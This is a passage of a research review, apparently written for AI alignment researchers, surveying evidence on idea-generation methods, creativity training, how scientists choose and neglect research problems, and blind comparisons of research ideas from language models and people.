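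In *Influence of the type of idea-generation method on the creativity of solutions*, Chulvi, González-Cruz and colleagues (2012) did measure usefulness, and their participants were more experienced than most. The 48 participants were either professional designers or designers and engineers on a doctoral programme, and they worked in 16 teams of three. Each team had an hour to design an office table for people who alternate between sitting and standing. Seven teams used the TRIZ contradiction matrix, and seven used SCAMPER, a checklist of questions about what one could substitute, combine, enlarge or leave out. One team brainstormed and one had no method. Two engineers, two designers and two ordinary users then rated each team's chosen design.

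| Method | Teams | Mean novelty | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIZ matrix | 7 | 0.404 | 0.683 |
| SCAMPER | 7 | 0.279 | 0.693 |
| Brainstorming | 1 | 0.836 | 0.549 |
| No method | 1 | 0.247 | 0.479 |

The informative comparison is between TRIZ and SCAMPER. TRIZ teams produced tables that were more novel than the SCAMPER teams' and about equally useful. This fits the result of Vargas Hernandez and colleagues and adds some reassurance about quality.

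Chulvi and colleagues also conclude that any method is better than none, but only one team of three people worked without a method, and that team may have done unusually badly. By the same standard, brainstorming would be the best method. The researchers added novelty and utility together, and utility would have to count more than three times as much as novelty before the brainstorming team's table scored below the average TRIZ table. One table is weak evidence for choosing brainstorming over TRIZ, and the low score of the team without a method deserves the same caution. The researchers do mention an earlier experiment in which brainstorming also led to novel but not very useful designs, though it had only three designs per method.

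*Influence of the method used in the generation of valid engineering concepts* had a broader set of measures. Participants first solved a problem with a method they had just learned, then solved a new one after learning four methods. Structured methods generally gave the best results across novelty, variety, quality and quantity, but students liked them least. An alignment researcher who finds a contradiction matrix tedious will probably stop using it, so the benefit in practice could be much smaller than in a classroom, where a teacher can require students to use the method.

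These results do not establish a general ranking of methods. *Experimental Assessment of TRIZ Effectiveness in Idea Generation* (Vargas Hernandez, Schmidt and Okudan Kremer, 2012) concludes that some methods suit some tasks better, depending on the desired outcome. It advises anyone recommending a method to state which people, task and setting the evidence comes from. For TRIZ, the evidence comes from engineering design.

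### Morphological charts

Engineers usually call a morphological box a morphological chart, and its dimensions are the functions a product must perform, such as folding and dispensing a burrito.

The most direct comparison with other methods is *Comparing Ideation Techniques for Beginning Designers*, by Daly, Seifert and colleagues (2016). They gave 102 first-year engineering students 25 minutes to work alone on a design problem. Each student used morphological analysis, brainstorming rules, or "design heuristics", a set of prompts for changing and developing a design. The students who brainstormed produced the most ideas. Judges rated the average idea in each group near the middle of the creativity scale. Ideas from morphological analysis and from the prompts were more elaborate than brainstormed ideas, but only the prompts made ideas more practical.

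Once Daly and colleagues adjusted for the number of ideas each student had, the three groups' sets of ideas did not differ significantly in diversity. This is the most disappointing result for the method, because the chart is supposed to help people explore a wider range of ideas. A defender could fairly reply that 25 minutes is hardly enough for a beginner to draw a good chart, let alone explore it.

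In other experiments, students were given a finished chart instead of drawing their own. In *Concept Exploration Through Morphological Charts*, students designed a burrito folder or a pet feeder from charts of different sizes and shapes. Charts with fewer functions tended to lead to better designs, although the largest chart did no worse than the smaller ones. Because every student had a chart, the experiments cannot show whether charts help. They do suggest that adding a dimension can lead to worse designs. Adding a column for "how the system gets its goals" to the alignment box would allow more combinations, but it might make good ones harder to find.

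People also explore a finished chart unevenly. Chawla (2018), in *Effect of Functional Ordering on Morphological Chart Exploration*, gave 67 third-year students charts for a clothes-ironing machine and a household recycling sorter. Each chart had five options for each of six functions, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and each student had 20 minutes to pick 20 promising ones. Students generally favoured the options on the left. In one set of choices that Chawla uses to explain the analysis, they took the first option about 35% of the time and the fifth about 15%, compared with 20% each for an even spread.

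Position may not fully explain the students' choices. Chawla varied the order of the functions but not the order of the options. On the ironing chart, the first option for turning electricity into heat was a heating element and the last was a microwave generator, so students who chose the heating element may have done so because it was a sensible choice. Separating the two explanations would require shuffling the options, which Chawla leaves for future work.

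Either explanation is a problem for a box meant to find neglected directions. If people favour whatever comes first, the results depend on how the table is laid out, which shuffling the options would fix. If they favour what looks familiar and sensible, they will arrive at directions they would have considered anyway. Choosing some combinations at random, and requiring the group to spend an hour on each before rejecting it, might help with this.

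### Training people to be creative

The largest body of experiments tests courses in creative thinking rather than single methods. *The Effectiveness of Creativity Training* (Scott, Leritz and Mumford, 2004) combined 70 studies and found that trained people outscored untrained people by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a training course.

For research, the differences between types of outcome matter more than the average. The effect was 0.84 on creative problem-solving exercises and 0.75 on tests of divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. It was only 0.35 for creative performance, meaning the things people went on to produce, and 0.24 for attitudes and behaviour. Many courses use exercises like those in the tests, so some of the larger effects may come from practice at taking the test.

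Even these numbers are probably too high. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024), in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, collected 169 studies from five decades, including 48 unpublished ones. The average effect was 0.53 standard deviations before they corrected for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes, and between 0.29 and 0.32 afterward. They also found many weaknesses in the studies' methods that had probably inflated even the corrected estimates.

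An effect of 0.3 would move an average person to about the 62nd percentile of an untrained group. That would justify taking a short course if it applied to the quality of someone's research. But the studies mostly measure performance on exercises, and the drop from 0.84 to 0.35 in the earlier review suggests that the benefit shrinks as the outcome gets closer to real work.

### Adding a language model

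Beginners find it hard to restate a problem as a TRIZ contradiction and to turn an abstract principle back into a specific solution. A language model might help with both steps. A recent experiment tested this on 114 engineering students, who each worked alone on one of three problems: a rig for testing plastic gears, a bracket for mounting an electric drive on a bicycle, or a way to get more power from a wind turbine. The researchers randomly assigned some students to use only the contradiction matrix, and the others to use it with an AI assistant and ready-made prompts. Engineers with doctorates then scored each student's best idea from 1 to 7 on feasibility, fit to the requirements, innovativeness and elaboration.

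Across all three problems, the assistant's effect on the average score was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). It made no detectable difference on the gear rig or the bracket, which needed specialist knowledge. On the wind turbine, a more general problem, students with the assistant did clearly better (*p* < 0.001). Some students working on the gear problem reported that the assistant redesigned the gears when they had asked about the testing rig.

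The wind turbine students were also specialising in AI and had more practice in writing prompts, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the problem or the students made the difference. The results therefore don't establish that language models help with general problems but not with specialised ones, which would be bad news for alignment. The researchers recommended an assistant that ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, and a model that understands the gear rig might well help with it.

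Students with the assistant did find the work easier. They rated the difficulty of defining a contradiction at 3.2 out of 7, against 4.4 for those without it, though they took about as long. Because everyone in the experiment used TRIZ, the results don't show whether the contradiction matrix contributed anything, which is what someone with access to a good language model now needs to know. A third group with the language model and no TRIZ would have shown this.

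In *Design creativity in AI*, Chulvi, Ruiz-Pastor and colleagues (2025) asked 22 final-year design students and a chatbot based on GPT-4 to use SCAMPER to design a two-person city vehicle and a small urban eco-park. Because both the students and the chatbot used SCAMPER, this study also can't show whether the method helped. The researchers concluded that such AI tools can inspire novel ideas but cannot yet identify which ones are technically feasible. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so newer models may be better at this.

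### From student designs to research agendas

On this evidence, TRIZ probably makes engineering ideas more novel and varied but slightly reduces their number. Morphological analysis makes them more elaborate, but the one direct test of its effect on diversity found no gain. The evidence on quality is limited and mixed. Any of these effects would carry over to alignment researchers choosing what to work on for years only if several further assumptions held.

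A method would help alignment researchers only if it showed them options they were missing. A first-year student may learn something from reading that feedback is an inventive principle, but a specialist in AI control has thought about feedback for years. Experience might also make a method more useful, because experts can become attached to familiar approaches and need a push to consider others. The experiments do not show which effect is larger. The only one with experienced designers had just one team working without a method for comparison.

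The benefit would also have to last longer than the session. Suppose a method lets someone reach in half an hour an idea they would otherwise have had within a week. In a half-hour experiment, this looks like a large gain in novelty. But it saves at most a week for a researcher who spends three months reading and talking to colleagues before choosing an agenda. A fair comparison would give the control group those three months too, and no experiment on these methods has given its control group nearly that long.

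To count as new in alignment research, an idea would have to be rare in the field, not just in a classroom. Alignment researchers have been posting proposals on public forums for years, so an idea that none of 30 colleagues thought of may already have been discussed there at length. If many researchers worked from the same published box and favoured the same few options, as Chawla's students did, the field might also become narrower, even if each researcher felt that they had searched widely.

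For these results to apply to alignment research, judges' ratings would have to track how valuable ideas are. Anyone who has used a desk can guess fairly well from a sketch whether a new one would wobble. But nobody has supervised a system much more capable than people, so ratings of proposals for doing so are a much weaker guide to their value. There is separate evidence on how well experts' early ratings predict research results.

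Finally, the starting idea would have to matter a lot to how an agenda turns out. Over five years, researchers drop experiments, hire people, borrow tools and change direction. Suppose the quality of the initial idea accounts for 10% of the variation in how well agendas do, a correlation of about 0.32. If the relationship is causal and roughly linear, a method that improves initial ideas by 0.3 standard deviations would improve agenda outcomes by only about 0.1 standard deviations. That might still justify an afternoon's work, given how much an agenda costs, but the improvement would be too small to notice by watching a few research groups.

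A training programme for new alignment researchers could run a better test than any of these. It could randomly assign half its participants to work through a box or a set of principles before choosing a project, and give the other half the same time to read and think. Experienced researchers would then rate the proposals without knowing which group each came from. The test would need about 350 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so several programmes would have to pool their participants over a few years.

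## Publication studies of how scientists choose problems

Design experiments last about an hour, but scientists' papers record the problems they chose over whole careers. To turn these choices into data, some researchers use the keywords attached to each paper. They build a network that links any two concepts that have appeared in the same paper, so a new paper can repeat existing links or add new ones. Others look at the journals in a paper's reference list and count how often earlier papers cited them together. Both groups treat a research problem as a combination of existing parts, much as a morphological box does, and they usually measure success by counting citations.

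### Cautious and risky choices in biomedicine

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, built such a network from 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry. (A sociology journal published the final version in 2015.) By 2008 it contained 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links. A "repeat" link joins two chemicals that earlier papers had joined. A "new" link joins two known chemicals for the first time, and a "jump" brings in a chemical that nobody had studied.

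Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in published papers were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, although the number of untried links between known chemicals rose from 22 for every known link in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists are not taking full advantage of their opportunities. They accept that most untried links may be worthless, but this weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. If the number of promising links grew only as fast as the literature, a constant share of new links would be about right.

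They also compared the citation counts of whole papers. A repeat paper contains only repeat links, a new paper has at least one new link but no new chemical, and a jump paper has at least one new chemical.

| Type of paper | Mean citations | Chance of publication needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | the same |
| New | 11.00 | 76% as high |
| Jump | 12.90 | 65% as high |

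The last column follows from dividing the averages. If a repeat project leads to a paper 80% of the time, a new project would need to succeed 61% of the time, and a jump 52%, to give the same expected number of citations. Foster and colleagues think risky projects succeed less often than that, so a scientist who wants citations should choose repeat projects. They may be right, but they are guessing at the failure rates, because they had no data on projects that never led to a paper.

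Risky papers also varied more in how many citations they received, which matters for who should take the risks. A funder with fifty grants can accept a strategy that usually fails and occasionally does very well, but a doctoral student with one project may not be able to. Winners of 137 scientific prizes had introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists. Foster and colleagues suspect that the hope of such recognition is why anyone takes these risks.

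### How efficiently biomedicine searches

A field could have good reasons to be cautious, so the share of repeats alone does not show that scientists are searching badly. In 2015, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, by Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, compared scientists' actual strategy with alternatives. It used more than 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents on over 30,000 molecules, according to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*.

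Ball, in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, reports that the researchers described a strategy by five parameters, such as how strongly scientists prefer molecules that already have many links. They measured its efficiency by the number of experiments needed to find a given share of the links now known. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) adds that they tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer. The more efficient strategies became riskier as a field matured, seeking links between more distant molecules. Real scientists instead concentrated more and more on central, well-studied molecules.

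The researchers also found that publishing failed experiments would speed up discovery. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters most in a mature field. Suppose a field has *N* possible experiments, and scientists choose among them at random without knowing what others have tried. They need about 0.69*N* attempts to cover half of the possibilities, since *N* ln 2 ≈ 0.69*N*, and about 3*N* to cover 95%. With a complete record of past attempts, they would need only 0.5*N* and 0.95*N*. Without the record, they therefore do 38% more work to cover half of the possibilities, and more than three times as much to cover 95%. Alignment researchers who abandon an agenda could help others avoid repeating their work by writing down why they abandoned it.

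The comparison with efficient strategies used the network that scientists had uncovered as its target, so no strategy got credit for finding a link that everyone had missed. This is a weakness for questions about neglected research. The comparison also counted all links equally. Ball points out that a chemist who works out how a known drug acts may add something very useful without adding a link.

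Two outside experts raised further doubts in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015). Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, said nobody had established that scientists chose cautious experiments because of policy rather than for good scientific reasons. The statistician John Ioannidis said synthesis and step-by-step progress may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation. But he agreed that incentives were poor, and thought very little truly innovative research could pass review by a panel of 30 well-established scientists.

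Rzhetsky himself said that concentrating on a small part of the network works in new fields, where many experiments have a high chance of success. Much of alignment is new in this sense. Researchers have been able to study the insides of large language models for only a few years, so crowding into that work may be efficient for now. But if the biomedical pattern holds, they may stay there after the easy results run out.

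### Unusual combinations in otherwise conventional work

Most papers combine familiar and unfamiliar material, so how bold or cautious a project is is partly a matter of degree. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) measured this mixture in 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often the pair occurred in the literature with how often it would occur by chance. They expressed the result as a z-score, the difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the standard deviation of the expected count. A high score means authors often cite the two journals together, and a negative score means they do so less often than chance would predict.

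So each paper has a range of scores. Uzzi and colleagues used the median to measure how conventional a paper was overall, and the lowest tenth to find its most unusual combinations. Papers that were highly conventional overall but contained some unusual combinations were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material.

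This finding is mildly discouraging for anyone who wants to pick an agenda by taking a strange combination from a box. The successful pattern looks more like an interpretability researcher with a thorough knowledge of existing work borrowing one technique from another field. The finding doesn't show that a combination of five unfamiliar parts would fail, but most of the highly cited papers didn't start that way.

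Journal pairs can also miss what is original in a paper. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) gives two examples from molecular biology. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA cited a chemical physics journal and a geophysics journal, a pair with a z-score of −26.7. David Baltimore's paper on the transfer of genetic information from RNA to DNA cited ordinary biology journals, including a pair with a z-score of 51. Baltimore's conclusion overturned what most biologists believed and earned him a share of a Nobel Prize, but a search for unusual references would have missed his paper.

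### How long recognition takes

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, used a stricter definition of novelty, based on pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more weight given to pairs that were harder to connect. They applied this measure to research articles from 2001 in all fields and tracked the articles' citations for about fifteen years.

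Highly novel papers were more likely than others to eventually rank among the 1% most cited, but less likely to do so in their first few years. Much of their extra recognition came from other fields, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Their citation counts also varied more, as Foster and colleagues found for risky work in chemistry.

A funder who judged new directions by citations after three years would therefore tend to drop the wrong ones. In alignment, the preference for novelty also depends on how much time one thinks is left. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within five years may reasonably prefer a conventional project that other researchers can use next year, even if an unusual one would earn more recognition after fifteen years.

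### Surprise and outsiders

Counting pairs ignores how several concepts fit together, so Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, modelled whole combinations. They used nearly 20 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Their model predicts the number of papers that will combine a given set of keywords as

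*λ* = *p* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

where *p* is the probability that all *n* keywords belong to the same underlying topic, and each *r* is how prominent a keyword is. A combination is surprising if *λ* is low, because its parts are far apart or obscure. Shi and Evans trained the model on earlier years and asked it to tell real new combinations of keywords from random ones. It did so more than 95% of the time in each of the three collections. Evans later worked with Jamshid Sourati on a model that searches for promising combinations which scientists are unlikely to try.

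Shi and Evans applied the same method to the journals each paper cited to get a separate measure of surprise. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 10% most cited of its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and papers with the most surprising journals were about four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that scored highest on both measures were hits.

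Shi and Evans also looked for where surprising papers came from. Authors with varied careers and teams with varied backgrounds did somewhat better than average. The strongest predictor was what they call an expedition, in which scientists from one field publish in a distant one. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. For patents, expeditions had no significant relation to hits, perhaps because inventors cross between fields so often that it is unremarkable.

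An alignment funder could read this as a reason to invite physicists or economists to work on alignment problems, which is a different policy from giving current researchers a better method of generating ideas. But the data include only outsiders who published, and many others may have tried a distant field, misunderstood its problem and left without publishing.

### Able researchers and missing failures

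The missing failures could explain a large part of these results. Suppose unusual and ordinary projects are equally good on average, and a hit is any project in the best 5% of either kind. If scientists publish the best half of their ordinary projects, 10% of the published ones will be hits. If colleagues and reviewers doubt unusual projects more, and only the best tenth are published, half of the published ones will be hits. This fivefold difference is about as large as the one Shi and Evans found, even though unusual projects have no advantage in this example.

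The example is extreme, since authors often find another journal for a rejected paper. But Shi and Evans expect that the success of surprising papers depends on the scepticism they have to overcome, and would like to test their measures on papers that failed peer review. A scientist who responded to the fivefold difference by making the next project more surprising, but no better, might gain nothing.

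Talent could also produce the correlation. A brilliant chemist may notice a promising link that others miss, and may also write clearly, attract good students and work at a university whose papers people read. Prize winners' riskier choices could then result from their ability or their security, and a less able colleague who copied those choices would not get the same results. Shi and Evans call for experiments on whether expeditions cause advances. One could offer randomly chosen scientists a year's funding to work in an unfamiliar field, and count failures as well as papers.

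Citations are a poor measure of progress even without these problems. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* notes that citations depend on the field and on social dynamics, and do not fully capture originality or usefulness. In alignment, the most cited work can even be the wrong work to pursue. Thousands of engineers may cite a training method because it makes chatbots more helpful, whether or not it would restrain a system with hidden aims, while an important theorem in agent foundations may get few citations because it has only ten readers. An agenda whose central assumption is false can collect citations for years if most of the field shares the assumption.

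### Why promising genes go unstudied

Genetics offers a better way to study neglect, because biologists have a list of human genes and some evidence of each gene's importance that does not depend on the number of papers about it. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) combined 36 sources of data on human genes and trained a model to predict the number of papers on each gene from 430 physical, chemical and biological features. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match in order, and a model with just 15 features did nearly as well.

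Many of these features affect how easy a gene was to study with older methods, such as how much of its protein a cell makes and how many tissues it is active in. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on related genes in animals and other organisms, the correlation rose to 0.87. Early attention also lasted. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

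Popular genes were more important on average. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as an association with a human trait or harm when a mutation disables them. But they received about 13 times as much attention. If an extra researcher contributes *k*/*R*, as in the earlier formula for neglectedness, and the signs of importance are a rough measure of *k*, then an extra researcher would achieve about three or four times as much on the least-studied genes as on the most-studied. This estimate leaves out how hard the least-studied genes are to study, which could reverse the conclusion for some of them.

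Difficulty no longer explains all the neglect. Scientists had never devoted a full paper to 27% of the genes, but 83% of these already had experimental data that could serve as a starting point. One gene had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, and appeared often in large experiments, but nobody followed it up for a long time.

The later paper *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that large experiments do identify such genes, but that scientists leave them out when they summarise and write up the results. Similarly, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that researchers passed over genes that large datasets had linked to the disease if few people had studied them before, although nobody could yet say how important each gene was.

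These findings suggest that producing more candidates would not have helped much. The neglected genes were already on a public list, often with supporting data. Scientists lacked a reason to choose them, and Stoeger and colleagues warn that working on little-studied genes may put a junior scientist's career at risk. Special funding did not obviously help either. Research supported by US National Institutes of Health grants meant for exploratory or innovative work showed the same imbalance as the rest of the literature, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications.

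Alignment resembles genetics in some of these respects. Researchers tend to work on what existing tools and available models make easy to study, and the catalogues already list small agendas that few people join. But nobody has a complete list of possible alignment agendas, or an easy measurement that indicates which ones matter. A morphological box could supply part of the list, but not the measurement.

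### Spreading out over second-best approaches

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that even if everyone in a field knew which approach was most promising, they should not all work on it. The community sometimes does best when some of its members work on an approach they consider second best.

For example, suppose a hundred researchers have a problem and two possible approaches, exactly one of which can succeed. Approach A has a 70% chance of being the right one, and approach B has a 30% chance. If *n* people work on the right approach, they solve the problem with probability *n*/(*n* + 10), so each extra person helps less than the one before.

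| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 64% |
| 74 | 26 | 83% |
| 63 | 37 | 84% |

If all the researchers choose the approach they think is more likely to be right, the result is the division in the first row. The best division, in the last row, has more than a third of the field working on an approach that probably won't work.

Kitcher also argued that less noble motives can improve the division. Suppose the researchers want credit, and those who solve the problem share it equally. A researcher on A can then expect 0.7/(*n* + 10) of the credit, and one on B can expect 0.3/(110 − *n*). These are equal when *n* is 74, which gives the middle row. Researchers who seek credit therefore do nearly as well as they would under perfect planning, and much better than if each sincerely backed the approach most likely to succeed. Researchers who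 care only about solving the problem can do better still if they ask what difference one more person would make to each approach, which is the reasoning behind working on neglected agendas.

The argument does not support working on every unpopular idea. If B had a 2% chance of being right, the best division would put five people on it, and below about 0.8% it would put nobody on it. Somebody who generates a hundred new agendas from a box still has to decide whether any of them passes that threshold, and estimates of such small probabilities are unreliable. The example also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Alignment researchers disagree strongly, which already spreads them across agendas, though not necessarily in good proportions.

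Several researchers have also tested how much members of a group should copy one another. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), groups of data scientists competed to solve statistical modelling problems, and the experimenters controlled how efficiently information could travel within each group. Across 16 competitions, groups with less efficient communication consistently found better solutions. However, *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) describes a long debate in which some researchers find that slower communication preserves useful diversity, and others find that faster communication works better.

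Simulations give some support to having a few people who ignore the consensus. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, communities of mostly "mavericks", who move freely between different models of the world, found the true model fastest. A community with equal numbers of each type of scientist also found it quickly. But finding the true model does little good if nobody recognises it, and a real maverick can spend a decade on something worthless.

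### Whether AI is narrowing the range of topics

AI tools may reduce the diversity of research, which matters if that diversity has value. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that relied on AI methods, including the machine learning of earlier decades. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and papers that built on the same AI-assisted work engaged 22% less with one another.

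Scientists who adopt AI may already be more productive or better funded, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference in output. The narrower range of topics is easier to explain, since AI methods work best on problems with plenty of data. If scientists move to those problems for that reason, each may gain while science as a whole neglects questions with little data.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, they measured how much random pairs differed in the terms they used. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. In physics and mathematics, the average distance hardly changed over the decade.

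In the health and life sciences it appeared to fall, and to fall faster after 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Bekkerman and colleagues found that this was mostly because journals had standardised their formats, so more papers contained the same phrases about licences, data availability and competing interests. After the researchers removed 105 such phrases, most of the decline disappeared. Some evidence of a faster decline remained in the health sciences, but it depended on a single year, 2025.

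The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Hao and colleagues compared research that used AI with research that did not, while Bekkerman and colleagues looked for a change in each discipline as a whole after 2022. AI-based papers could cover a narrower range without changing the average much if other papers still covered the rest.

An average over random pairs also changes little when papers crowd into one topic. A hypothetical discipline might have papers spread evenly over 100 topics, with a distance of 0.90 between papers on the same topic and 0.98 between all others. If a tenth of all the papers moved to a single topic, the average distance would fall by only 0.0008. In the life sciences, Bekkerman and colleagues could not rule out an extra fall of more than five times that size by 2025. They had only three years of data after 2022, so they could easily have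 missed a modest effect of language models.

Computer science was the only discipline in which the average distance clearly declined, falling by 0.016 over the decade. The decline was almost linear, began well before ChatGPT's release, and slowed slightly afterwards. The researchers attribute it to the field's convergence on deep learning and generative AI. "Interpretability" was not among the thousand most common terms in computer science papers in 2015, but it ranked 172nd by 2025.

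Some of that convergence is good for alignment, since researchers can test their ideas on the kind of system that companies are deploying. It also means many researchers now depend on the same assumption, that dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. Kitcher's argument implies that some people should stay on agendas that don't need that assumption, even if most of the field thinks it is probably true.

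## Experiments comparing research ideas from language models and from people

Publication records show which topics scientists worked on after adopting AI, but not what the models had suggested to them. Since 2024, researchers have examined the suggestions directly. Some have asked whether a single idea from a language model is as good as one from a researcher, and others whether a large set of model ideas is as varied as a set of human ones. A model could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If it gave a hundred alignment researchers the same excellent idea, each would have a good project, but the field would have only one new direction.

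### A blind comparison from 2024

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large blind comparison. Their 104 participants were researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text. Of these, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them, with 24 doing both. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

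Each writer picked one of seven topics, including safety, and had ten days to propose a new way of prompting language models. They received $300 each, and the five best earned another $1,000. For every human proposal, the model supplied one on the same topic. It looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, and ranked the distinct ones by comparing them in pairs. For a third group of proposals, Si chose the best machine ideas by hand. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the human proposals from the machine ones.

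| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas | Machine ideas, ranked by the model | Machine ideas, ranked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Only the novelty advantage was statistically significant for both groups of machine-generated ideas in all three of Si and colleagues' tests. The small difference in feasibility could easily be due to chance.

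The comparison was somewhat unfair to people. Most of the writers thought of their idea on the spot, spent about five and a half hours on the task, and rated the idea at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The comparison included only the top-ranked 2 to 6% of the model's distinct ideas. Someone choosing a five-year research agenda would presumably also be more selective than the writers were.

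The reviewers also often disagreed about which ideas were good. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked whether the ideas one half rated best and worst were also the other's best and worst. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished conference papers agree 66 to 72% of the time. Overall scores correlated strongly with scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with scores for feasibility (0.10).

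The model's ideas had a narrow range. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and included an instruction not to repeat them. New ideas became rarer as the run went on, until the number of distinct ideas levelled off, so asking for 40,000 would probably have added little. The exact count depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as duplicates. There is no comparable figure for people, because nobody has asked a researcher for 4,000 ideas.

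### What happened when people carried out the ideas

A high score for a proposal is useful only if the research turns out well. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea on it, without learning whether a person or the model had written it. They carried out 19 ideas from people and 24 from the model.

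The researchers had three months and worked an average of 103 hours. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. Each submitted code and a four-page paper, and 58 reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews. Paying the researchers and reviewers cost roughly $120,000, excluding computing costs, which helps explain why most comparisons evaluate only the proposals.

| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
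|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The ideation–execution gap is the drop from the first score to the second. It was significantly larger for machine ideas than for human ideas on all four measures. On effectiveness, for example, scores fell by 1.88 points for machine ideas and 0.05 for human ideas.

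The human ideas ended up slightly ahead on every measure, but with one data point per idea, none of the differences was statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the machine ideas lost their lead, but not whether the human ideas were better. Both groups' average overall scores were below 4, a score that means rejection from a major conference on the reviewers' scale.

Part of the drop may be luck. In the first study, reviewers expected machine ideas to be about 0.4 points more effective than human ones. Among the 43 ideas that people carried out, that lead was 1.17 points. If the extra 0.8 points came from generous reviewers, those points would have disappeared in a second round of reviews even without any experiments. Scores for machine ideas fell 1.83 points more than scores for human ideas, so about 1 point of that difference would remain.

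Most of the remainder seems to come from differences in what reviewers could see. When reading a proposal, they tended to assume that the method would work. One reviewer said a machine-generated idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers who saw the results could tell whether the method had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements.

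The model was also worse at planning within a budget. Six of its 24 ideas called for people to rate the outputs, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One reviewer had praised the plan in one of these ideas to consult native speakers, but a later reviewer criticised the finished project for lacking human evaluation. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the overall result. Another of the model's ideas relied on a dataset that does not exist.

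Six of the 43 projects were about safety, too few to analyse separately. Two came from people and four from the model. The paper's randomly selected examples include three of the six. A human idea for making a system behave as if it had forgotten certain knowledge scored 5.3 overall, and two AI-generated ideas for defending models against malicious prompts scored 4.8 and 4.5. All three scores were above the average for their group.

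These ideas are single techniques, much smaller than an agenda such as scalable oversight. The rules also kept the researchers from dropping a method that failed and trying another, as people do on a real agenda. The freedom to switch methods might make the gap smaller for agendas. But an agenda rests on more assumptions than a prompting technique does, and reviewers of a proposal may be just as willing to take those for granted.

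### How much ground a set of ideas covers

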